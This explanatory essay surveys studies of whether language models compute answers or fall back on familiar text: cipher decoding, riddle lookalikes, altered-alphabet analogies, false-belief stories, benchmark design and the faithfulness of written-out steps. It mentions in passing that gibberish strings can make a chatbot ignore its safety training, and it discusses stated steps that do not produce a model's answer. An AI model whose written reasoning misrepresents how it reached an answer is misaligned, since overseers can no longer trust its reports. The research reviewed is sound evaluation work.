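McCoy and colleagues also tested all 25 possible shifts. The three most common in a large sample of web text were 1, the simplest example; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of these and less than 3% on every other shift. A shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13, but it is over 100 times rarer in web text.

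The difference in accuracy between shifts is stronger evidence against a general procedure than the effect of likely sentences. A noisy but general decoding method would do better on likely sentences, but it would work about as well for a shift of 12 places as for 13. Without written steps, GPT-4 evidently had no such method, only separate abilities for a few popular shifts. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it probably had something more general, although its accuracy also jumped at 13.

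GPT-4's wrong answers on rare shifts were often famous quotations. When the correct answer was a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university, it answered "To be or not to be, that is the question". Bayes' rule would predict this too, because if the likelihoods are nearly equal for all outputs, the model's answer comes almost entirely from the prior.

The models also did better on the common versions of other tasks. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were reasonably good at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poor at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. All five models were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

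#### The weaker effect of the input

On most tasks, the probability of the input made little or no difference. The exception was giving a public figure's birthday, where all five models did much better with well-known names. Birthdays are arbitrary facts, so a model needs to have seen them.

*Adam's Law* (2026) reports a larger effect on mathematics problems. With more common wording for the same problems, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 64% to 72% and Llama 3.3's from 80% to 89%. This test is less clean than the ciphers because unusual wording may also be harder to understand, for people as well as models.

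#### What McCoy and colleagues did not claim

They said they were not claiming that language models can't do these tasks. Their claims have the form "for LLMs, X is harder than Y", so they could use plain prompts as long as they tested X and Y in the same way. When they let GPT-4 write out its steps, it decoded much better, but likely sentences and common shifts were still easier. They also noted that a model can do much better on such tasks by writing and running a program, and that it is remarkable for a next-word predictor to decode rot-13 at all.

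### With written-out steps

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) studied decoding with written steps in more detail. GPT-4 decoded seven-letter strings one letter at a time, then wrote out the whole string. Some of the correct answers were common words such as "mariner", and others were nonsense such as "xcbrouw". In rot-13, GPT-4 got 70% of the common words right and 26% of the nonsense strings.

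The individual letters don't account for the difference. In both groups, the letters that GPT-4 wrote in its steps spelled the right answer in only 16 cases out of 100. The whole gap came from the last step, when it put the letters together. With a shift of 4, this step helped with common words and did harm with nonsense:

| 100 strings each, shift of 4 | Letters in the steps all right | Final answer right |
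|---|---|---|
| Common words | 26 | 53 |
| Nonsense strings | 21 | 8 |

At that point the model only had to copy seven letters, and the prior still changed the result. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an output with the same effect. GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It decoded every letter correctly in its steps, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe", but its final answer was "ranker zlmqwe". It replaced the string that resembles an English word and copied the other one correctly.

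Prabhakar and colleagues also found good evidence of computation. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then rose again towards 25. A model that moves along the alphabet in whichever direction is shorter, with some chance of error at each place, would produce this pattern. The exception was again 13, where accuracy jumped even though the distance is greatest. In a statistical model of GPT-4's results, the number of places moved, how common the shift is and the probability of the answer each had a separate effect.

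GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. Prabhakar and colleagues infer that it had the core abilities for decoding and that something else interfered when it worked with letters. The prior could well be what interfered, since few sequences of numbers are much more likely than others. But the number task also removes the need to know each letter's place in the alphabet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

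### The follow-up on o1

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave some of the same tests to a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the shift cipher, its accuracy was 92% for the most likely sentences and 47% for the least likely. Both scores were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. GPT-4's gap may have been smaller partly because its scores were closer to zero. On all four tasks in which the researchers varied the answer's probability, o1 also tended to write more intermediate tokens when the answer was unlikely.

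The effect of task rarity had mostly disappeared in o1, which at first did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. Many of its scores were close to 100%, though, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12, but only when the sentence was not a likely one. It used many more tokens to form acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, even though its accuracy was 99.9%. So a test that measures only accuracy can miss the effect in a strong model.

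McCoy and colleagues suggest that the prior could affect o1 as it generates tokens, as in GPT-4's last step, or could affect which of several lines of thought o1 accepts, if it treats a plausible-looking answer as more likely to be right. OpenAI had not published enough about o1 to decide between these explanations.

The effect survived reward training, even though that training rewards right answers however improbable they are. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers trained small models on puzzle games played by a Bayesian player, so they knew both the exact prior and the right action. Before reward training, the models hedged between actions as the player did. Reward training made them choose firmly, in whichever direction the reward favoured.

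When the right action was rare, however, a training run either learned it everywhere or not at all. The result depended on how many groups of attempts were expected to include a success with that action. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning it. For example, if an action succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and each group has 8 attempts, it would take about 44,000 groups to get 35 that include a success. Rewards may therefore not help with answers that are improbable enough. The models had at most 85 million weights, so this mechanism is a plausible explanation of o1's behaviour but has not been demonstrated.

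### Models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of the cipher tests on newer models. Related tests suggest that the effect has disappeared on some simple tasks but not all.

Counting seems to have improved the most. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 counted exactly at every length up to about 317, apart from a few isolated errors, and then failed abruptly. This looks more like a procedure with a limited capacity. If common numbers were still much easier, the model would make errors throughout that range and do better at 50, 100 and 200.

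The best evidence that the effect persists comes from models that read text in images. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) made 781 pictures in which a misspelled word appears in a scene that suggests the normal spelling, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. They asked 15 models to return exactly the text inside a red outline. Each model sometimes returned the normal word instead, even when the print was clear. The rate of this error ranged from 8% to 59%, with 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for GPT-5.2.

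These rates changed as we would expect from Bayes' rule. Blurring the letters makes the likelihood less precise, and GPT-5.5's rate rose from 19% to 40%. Covering the rest of the picture in grey weakens the prior, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 30% to 11% although the letters were unchanged. Cheng and colleagues chose the pictures to create a conflict, so the rates don't apply to ordinary signs. Reading a sign requires little reasoning, but it is a fair test of the prior because it has one right answer that doesn't depend on what is usual.

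Extra intermediate tokens did not help here. At two of the three sizes of Qwen3-VL, the thinking version wrongly restored the normal spelling 17 to 18 points more often than the non-thinking version. At the largest size there was no difference. In one case, the smallest model's intermediate text included the printed "uher", followed by doubts about it, and the final answer was "usher". This resembles the second explanation for o1, in which a model rejects a correct answer because it looks implausible.

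In *EsoLang-Bench*, a test of rare tasks, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in five obscure languages. Python has at least 340 times as many public code repositories as any of these languages. Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop mainly to unfamiliarity.

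But the languages also differ in difficulty, as their inventors intended. In one of them, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. All five can solve any problem that Python can, but the program may be far longer and more awkward. The scores also don't follow rarity closely. The models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, and worse in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. Shifts of 12 and 13 made a much better comparison because they are equally hard.

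A test's design can also produce the expected result by itself. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) used multiple-choice questions in which all three wrong options were more popular than the right one. It reports a strong negative correlation between being correct and choosing a popular option in every family of models. But the right answer was always the least popular option, so even random guessing would produce a negative correlation. Comparing the models' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on similar questions without the popularity gap would give better evidence.

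#### Probable according to what?

All these tests need a measure of which answers are probable, and word counts are a poor one. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories. The models often gave the same answer ("Sahara" made up 99% of the answers in its category), but the top answer was the category's most common word in ordinary text in only 14 categories. If the models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency, the top answer's share would have averaged 12% instead of 63%.

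Context explains some of this, since a word's prior probability as an answer to "name a desert" differs from its prior probability in English generally. Post-training probably explains some of it too. GPT-2's estimates were a reasonable choice for the original cipher tests because they take the whole sentence into account. For a current model, a better measure would be the probability that the model itself assigns to the answer without seeing the coded message, if the developer makes those probabilities available. Without that measure, an experimenter could find no effect just because the supposedly unlikely answers weren't unlikely for that model.

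### What the effect is evidence of

Language models are more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where that probability should be irrelevant. This is good evidence that training on text affects how they do those tasks. McCoy and colleagues expect this effect in any system that models the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. They also expect lower accuracy on rare tasks in any system that learns statistically.

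It is much weaker evidence that a model doesn't reason. GPT-4 still decoded 13% of the shuffled sentences, though nobody had written them before and the prior favours other text. It could hardly have done so by luck, so in those cases it must have computed all or nearly all of the letters from the code. A mixture of computation and expectation fits the results better than either alone. On this account, the model computes an answer with some error, and its expectations about text then shift the answer towards something familiar.

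A pull toward probable answers is sometimes reasonable. It helps to consider which words are likely when reading a smudged sign, and people's beliefs similarly affect how they judge logical arguments. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than language models on tasks like these, but they didn't test any people. The pull is a fault when the instructions are to copy or calculate exactly and the evidence is clear, as it was for many of the misspelled signs.

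Tests of whether a model reasons should use problems with improbable answers. Suppose a model that decodes gets 90% of both ordinary and shuffled sentences right, while one that guesses from a few letters gets 45% of ordinary sentences and 0.1% of shuffled ones. A right answer to an ordinary sentence only doubles the odds that the model decodes, while a right answer to a shuffled one multiplies them by 900. Wrong answers are harder to interpret, because the occasional errors of a model that follows a general procedure would also tend toward the familiar answer.

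The effect also matters to people who only use the answers. Errors that come from the prior look like normal text, so "changed" in a decoded message or "usher" in a transcript is harder to notice than a random slip. The risk is greatest with unusual names, serial numbers and deliberate departures from standard wording, where the unlikely text is often the part someone needs.

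## Changing the problem and seeing what the answer follows

The cipher tests varied the probability of the right answer, and experimenters can vary other features of a problem in the same way. A matched variant changes one feature of a problem and keeps the rest the same, so experimenters can trace any change in the answers to that feature.

Some matched variants change what a problem requires while keeping its wording similar, as when Ana gives away her brother's pencils instead of her own. Others, such as the disguised Blocks World problems, reword a problem without changing what it requires.

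If a model works from the content, its answer should depend on whose pencils Ana gave away, and it should be able to stack blocks whatever they are called. Both are worth testing, because a program that answered "69" to anything resembling the pencil problem would pass every test that only changed Ana's name.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to make a lookalike without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the lookalike, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. In another riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the lookalike, they catch four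 fish, and there are four people.

Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, for a total of 5,400 responses. A hundred people each answered three riddles and three lookalikes. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per question, but found that some questions had other logically valid answers, so their main results count those as correct too. The pattern is the same under either scoring rule.

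| | Real riddles | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

The human scores show that the real riddle is clearly harder than the other version for someone who has to work it out. The models did better on the real riddle, as we would expect if they had memorized it.

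To check this, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle's words and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Across the nine models, those that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them.

The lookalikes make this check more informative than an ordinary contamination test. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the lookalike. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the riddle and by 0.76 on the lookalike. That increase would lower a model's chance of solving a lookalike from 50% to about 43%. The effect isn't large, but general weakness at word problems wouldn't produce it, because a weak model would do worse on both versions.

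Models' wrong answers to the riddle lookalikes involved a trick 90.8% of the time. Fascendini and colleagues compare this with people's errors on the real riddles, where 57.6% of errors came from taking the question too literally. I would rather compare models' and people's errors on the same questions.

People looked for a trick in 11.6% of the lookalikes and got 19.5% of all the lookalikes wrong, so looking for a trick can explain at most about 60% of their errors. The models' errors were still more one-sided than people's, but the difference is smaller because people sometimes made this mistake too.

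### What the riddles leave open

In a study by Fascendini and colleagues, models looked for a trick in 82.7% of real riddles and 49.7% of lookalikes, a difference of 33 points, compared with 52 points for people. So the problem's content did affect the models' approach, though less than it affected people's. The study's conclusion that models don't evaluate a problem's content to decide whether it calls for a trick is stronger than these figures support.

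Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest exception. It could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it solved 86.0% of the lookalikes, while Claude solved 34.6%. Its drop of 10 points amounts to three riddles out of 30. Both models are next-token predictors, so evidently neither that nor being able to recite a riddle forces a model to give the familiar answer.

The test conditions also favoured quick, familiar answers. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore apply to models answering more or less immediately, which isn't how people use the strongest models on hard problems. Writing out steps helped models drop a remembered answer when researchers changed a number in school mathematics problems. But it didn't help models copy misspelled signs, so we can't assume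 it would correct their answers to the riddles.

The wording of the lookalikes is a further difficulty. Nine of the 30 ask how something is possible, and seven more end with "What am I?" Someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday seems to be hinting that the obvious answer is wrong. A model might understand the calendar and still guess that the questioner wants a trick. Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that expecting a trick is rational if questions of this form nearly always have one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether a trick is needed.

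This reply works for some of the questions. If four fish give everyone one each, the party can't be just a grandfather, a father and a son, so the trick answer contradicts the question. In other questions, the trick answer is possible but unnecessary. People who read the same wording mostly gave the plain answer, which also counts against the objection. But each person saw riddles and lookalikes mixed together and could notice that some questions had no trick, an advantage the models lacked because they got every question in a separate conversation.

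A follow-up could separate these explanations by asking "Why did he leave on a Monday?" or by warning models that some questions are straightforward. If the models' scores then rose to the human level, the original errors would mostly have been misunderstandings of what the questioner wanted. If they didn't, the case for pattern completion would be much stronger.

### Letter strings in an altered alphabet

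Changing how a problem looks risks making it take more work to solve. Psychologists and AI researchers have argued about this risk in letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter devised to study how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m.

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems. They concluded that it appeared to have an emergent ability to reason by analogy, meaning one nobody had specifically trained it for.

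Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the tests with made-up alphabets. Some had between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. If b and u trade places, the alphabet begins a u c d e, and the letter after a is u. Every prompt included the full alphabet, and the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one.

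On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger. This contrast was weaker on harder problems, such as those where the second string ran backwards. On problems with one such complication, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 27%. Symbols also lowered people's scores sharply on these problems.

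Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, in which the solver finds the missing entry in a three-by-three grid. In the 2023 study, the missing entry was always in the bottom right corner.

| | Original | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference in this test, so they don't make these models fail in general. GPT-4's score fell 33 points when the gap was moved, even though it could identify the gap's location in all nine positions. A plausible explanation is that when the gap comes last, the model can solve the matrix by continuing the text. When the gap is elsewhere, the model has to use entries that come after it. Whatever the cause, a general method for finding the rule shouldn't depend so heavily on the gap's position.

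#### The reply about counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered an earlier version of this work and a similar critique by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. They argued that an altered alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models of the time were bad at counting items in lists.

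Researchers gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up the positions of letters, then worked out the rule and applied it. It got 70 of 120 problems right, about the same rate as people and much higher than GPT-4 without code. It did equally well with an alphabet the researchers had just invented, so it can't have remembered the answers.

Some of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative to the intended rule. For example, suppose a d c b e becomes a b c d e. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For m j k l i, sorting gives i j k l m, while swapping gives m l k j i. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed an alternative rule of this kind, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

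The reply by Webb and colleagues shows that GPT-4 could solve these analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet, which is good evidence against the view that it only matched them to familiar ones. It is weaker evidence that counting was the whole problem. GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code usually wrote a long explanation first, so the written steps may have helped as much as the code. Lewis and Mitchell's finding that models could usually name the next letter is also some evidence against the counting explanation, though finding one letter is easier than keeping track of several.

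One group of problems does support it directly. When a sequence had to continue by skipping a letter, GPT-4 got 9 out of 10 problems wrong. The one it got right was the only one where it had used code to measure the gaps between letters in the example.

Both sides have a point, because they were testing different claims. Lewis and Mitchell showed that the models' success was fragile, which matters for predicting how a model will do on new problems. Webb and colleagues found that failing a variant doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks the ability the test is named after. Neither study included reasoning models.

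### Who knows where the book is?

A similar dispute concerns stories about false beliefs. In one, John puts a book in a box and leaves, and then someone moves the book to a basket. To say where John will look, a reader has to keep track of what John knows as well as where the book is. Psychologists have long used such stories to study "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe and want.

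In 2023 Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in large language models, because they did well on stories of this kind. Tomer Ullman replied the same year that the models failed after small alterations that kept the familiar plot but changed what the character could know. For instance, someone who finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" will expect chocolate, but if the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn.

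*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used a more balanced design, testing 41 models with public weights on 12 stories, each in 16 versions. The main difference between versions was whether John was present when the book moved. Every version mentioned each location twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which came last, so a model couldn't succeed just by naming the location mentioned last.

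They measured conditional probabilities directly. Each story stopped just before the location, and they calculated

ln P(box | story) − ln P(basket | story)

A positive result means the model favours the box, where John left the book. The result should be positive if John was away when the book was moved and negative if he saw the move.

John's presence reliably shifted this number in the right direction in 14 of the 41 models. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The 613 human participants, who completed one story each, were right 82.7% of the time. Model accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

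For about a third of these models, the estimated probability of the next word depended on what a character could have seen. Estimating conditional probabilities and keeping track of beliefs are compatible here, because keeping track of beliefs helps with estimating the probabilities. The dependence was weaker than in people, though, and none of the models' probabilities fully accounted for the human answers. Some of the remaining 27 models may have an effect too small to detect with 12 stories.

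Trott and colleagues also varied the last sentence. People were more likely to name the box after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", although John's knowledge was the same. Many models showed the same bias, and the size of the human effect was in the middle of the models' range. A system may therefore reason even if its answers sometimes change with the wording.

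The study left out the leading closed models, which might well do better, and its main test required models to answer without writing anything first. Its results are better evidence about what a medium-sized model can learn from predicting text than about the limits of current systems.

### From new numbers to consistency

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) has the best-known matched variants in mathematics. It turned school word problems into templates and generated new versions with other names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions that required the same steps, and adding a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores sharply. The models tested are now two years old, and the one-number edits described earlier are a more recent test of the same kind.

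*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on variants of much simpler tasks, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

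On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. Under the stricter measure, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four attempts, 16 right answers in all. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

A model will inevitably score lower when it has to get 16 answers right instead of one. If it had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of the families, because 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61. The best models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families, while they get every answer right in most of the others. This looks more like trouble with particular tasks than general unreliability.

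Many of those tasks involve seeing. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. A model that miscounts mugs may still reason correctly from the wrong count. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text, which fits the explanation that many errors come from perception.

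The error rates also don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores. People would complete about 21% of the families if their errors were independent. Their errors surely cluster as well, so the real figure would be higher, but it is hard to call 85.8% a failure without knowing that figure.

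The combined score also doesn't separate two kinds of failure. A model can fail a family of problems because it answers the same question differently on repeated tries, or because it always solves the original and always fails one variant. Only the second pattern suggests that its method depends on how the problem looks. Distinguishing the two requires separate scores for repeats and variants.

### Designing a matched variant

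The most useful step is to write down, before the test, which wrong answer each explanation predicts. In the problem about Ana's brother's pencils, matching a template would produce 69, while a slip in arithmetic could produce 83 or 94. A test scored only as right or wrong would not distinguish these errors. Explaining the errors afterwards is much less convincing, because some explanation can be found for almost any set of mistakes.

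Comparing a model's errors with people's can help, but it needs care. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 questions about which explanation best fits an observation. People got 82.5% right on the questions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, and 47.8% on those it got wrong. The paper argues that a model that had memorized the answers wouldn't get the same questions wrong as people. This is a good argument against memorization, but a model that imitates human text could also reproduce human mistakes. People's below-chance score on the questions the model got wrong also suggests that some of them were misleading or had a doubtful answer key.

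A human control group shows whether a change that looks harmless really is. On Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems, people did equally well with altered alphabets, so the models' drop needed an explanation specific to models. On the harder problems with symbols, people's scores dropped too. The comparison is fair only if people and models get the same instructions, the same opportunity to work things out and the same mixture of questions. Prior knowledge of the material also matters. The riddle study discarded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle but kept answers to riddles the models could recite, so the models' higher score on real riddles is weak evidence of reasoning.

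The two versions should also be equally hard for a solver who uses the intended method. Human scores and the number of steps are two measures of difficulty. If the versions can't be equally hard, the variant should be the easier one, as in the riddle study, because a drop in score is then hard to attribute to difficulty. The unfamiliar automata described earlier were much larger than the textbook ones, so a drop there could be due to their size.

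Each question needs several runs because the program picks tokens at random. But repeats don't replace a variety of questions. If a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same riddle, ten runs on each of 30 riddles provide little more information than one run on each. A score of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with 6 for 300 unrelated questions.

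It also helps to score each real riddle and its lookalike as a pair, which counts only when both answers are right. A model that treats every question as a trick question could get every real riddle right and every lookalike wrong, averaging 50% without distinguishing the two, but it would score zero on pairs. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.6 could have solved at most 35% of the riddle pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro must have solved at least 82%.

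Even a right answer to both versions can come from an unintended rule. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a test in which people and reasoning models had to work out how one coloured grid turns into another, apply the rule to a new grid, and state it in words. When they produced the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, and the models about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models' stated rule was wrong, or it fitted the examples without using the concept the puzzle was about. An experimenter who knows of such a rule can build another variant in which the intended and unintended rules give different grids, and see which grid the model produces.

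## Testing whether the written-out steps produce the answer

A reasoning model writes intermediate tokens before it answers, and they usually read like a record of how it reached its answer. For the problem about Ana's pencils, a model might write "7 × 12 = 84" and "84 − 15 = 69" before answering 69. Those lines could be correct, useful to the model, or the source of its answer. These are separate properties, so the lines alone don't prove that the model reasoned, though many people would take them as proof.

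Steps help if the model gets more problems right when it writes them than when it answers immediately. They are valid if each one is correct and the answer follows from them. They cause the answer if changing them would change the answer, for example if replacing "84" with "94" in the model's text would change its answer from 69 to 79. A model that recalled 69 from its training text could write valid steps that had no effect on its answer. Invalid steps can also cause an answer, as when a miscopied number leads to a wrong result. Faithfulness, the degree to which stated steps reflect what produced the answer, is mainly about causation.

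### What reward training checks

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that researchers see that the steps help and wrongly assume that they are also valid and faithful. They point out that in reward training a program checks the final answer but typically nothing checks the intermediate tokens, so nonsense followed by a right answer earns the same reward as a valid argument. The steps therefore need not mean what they appear to mean.

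The written-out steps can also be hard to read. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reward alone, and the model's steps mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the version it released, DeepSeek added training and filtering to make the steps easier to read.

Kambhampati and colleagues recommend neutral terms. They would replace "reasoning trace" and "thoughts" with "intermediate tokens" or "derivational trace", and "the model is thinking" with "the model is generating intermediate tokens". They make an exception for tool calls, such as a command to run a program, because other software has to interpret and act on them.

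They also suggest, as a speculation, that intermediate tokens work as additions to the prompt. For a task T there may be some extra text A such that

P(correct answer | T and A) > P(correct answer | T)

and training teaches the model to write a useful A for each T. Such text might make no sense to people, just as some strings of gibberish can get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. But a valid argument would also satisfy the formula, since correct working makes a correct answer more likely. The formula restates that the steps help and leaves open why.

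The point about rewards is sound, but reward training can still favour valid steps indirectly. If a model writes "94" and then answers 79, that attempt gets no reward, and training makes the error rarer. Reward training can improve the steps in this way only where the answer depends on them. Kambhampati and colleagues claim that any meaning in intermediate tokens may be accidental and that users shouldn't rely on it, not that the tokens can never be meaningful. In an experiment by their group, people who saw a model's intermediate tokens, or a summary of them, were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer.

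### Search traces from the wrong maze

It is hard to say whether pages of "hmm" and "wait" amount to a valid argument. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this difficulty by training models on steps that a program can check. The task was to find a path from a start to a goal in a grid of 30 × 30 squares, some of them walls. The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm, which keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

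f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. For example, a square 5 moves from the start that is 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal has f = 5 + 7 = 12. The trace records each square that A* adds to the list and each one it finishes with.

The researchers trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* trace and a correct path. Their checking program repeated every operation in a model's trace and rejected the trace if any operation was illegal, such as moving into a wall. They trained other models on "swapped" data, in which each maze came with its own correct path but a different maze's trace.

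| Steps in the training data | Correct paths, mazes without loops | Correct paths, mazes that can have loops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | Not reported |
| From the same maze | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| From a different maze | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace before a correct path, yet they did at least as well as the others on the type of maze they had trained on. As the proportion of swapped traces in the training data rose, accuracy dipped, then recovered as that proportion approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the steps need to be consistent rather than correct. They also gave the models reward training. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, this raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while its share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

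This is excellent evidence that steps can help without being valid. The paper has weaker evidence for its claim that, even in models trained on correct traces, a valid trace and a correct answer don't reliably occur together. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths followed a completely valid trace. In a separate test, the figure fell to 51.8% on the hardest mazes, where A* needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. But a trace of that length has about 850 operations, and a model that got each one right 99.9% of the time would produce a flawless trace only 43% of the time, so isolated errors could explain most of the fall.

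The experiment also changed only what the models trained on. It shows that a model can learn to do without valid steps, but a model trained on valid steps might still use them. To find out, someone would have to edit the trace while such a model was working from it, for instance by blocking a corridor, and see whether the path changed.

The same study gives reason to doubt that longer traces mean a model is working harder. The rank correlation between the length of the model's trace and that of A* was 0.98 on mazes of the familiar type but 0.02 on an unfamiliar type. However, the model solved none of the unfamiliar mazes in the main test, so the low correlation may only show that its traces are uninformative when it fails. Kambhampati and colleagues also report that a model trained on complex mazes failed on grids with no walls in the way and often wrote extremely long traces, sometimes until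 it reached its length limit.

### Dots in place of steps

Steps from the wrong maze might help because they give the model more computation. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens before the answer allow it to do more, whatever their content.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this by replacing the steps with rows of dots. In one task, a small model had to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 qualifies because the digits of its last three items add up to 10 in both places (1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7), which leaves zero once the carry is ignored. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer, but failed without them even after five times as much training. On a second task, the model with dots reached 94%.

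The model's internal state can differ at each dot, even though the dots look identical to a reader. One dot's position can hold the sum of the first and second items, the next can hold the sum of the first and third, and so on. A later layer then checks whether any remaining item completes one of those sums, and the position that produces the answer collects the results.

The models learned to use the dots only if their training data also included written steps that split the problem into independent parts. Steps that depended on earlier results, as most steps in human working do, didn't teach them this. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which were current shortly before the study, got no benefit from filler on ordinary question and mathematics benchmarks. But *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that much larger models now carry out several steps of computation over dots or a count such as "1 2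 3 4 5", and that researchers can recover the intermediate values from the models' internal states.

These results are evidence against treating the text as a record of the computation, but not evidence that the model isn't reasoning. A model that adds pairs of numbers while it prints dots is working through the content of the problem, even though none of that work appears in its text.

### Altering and deleting steps

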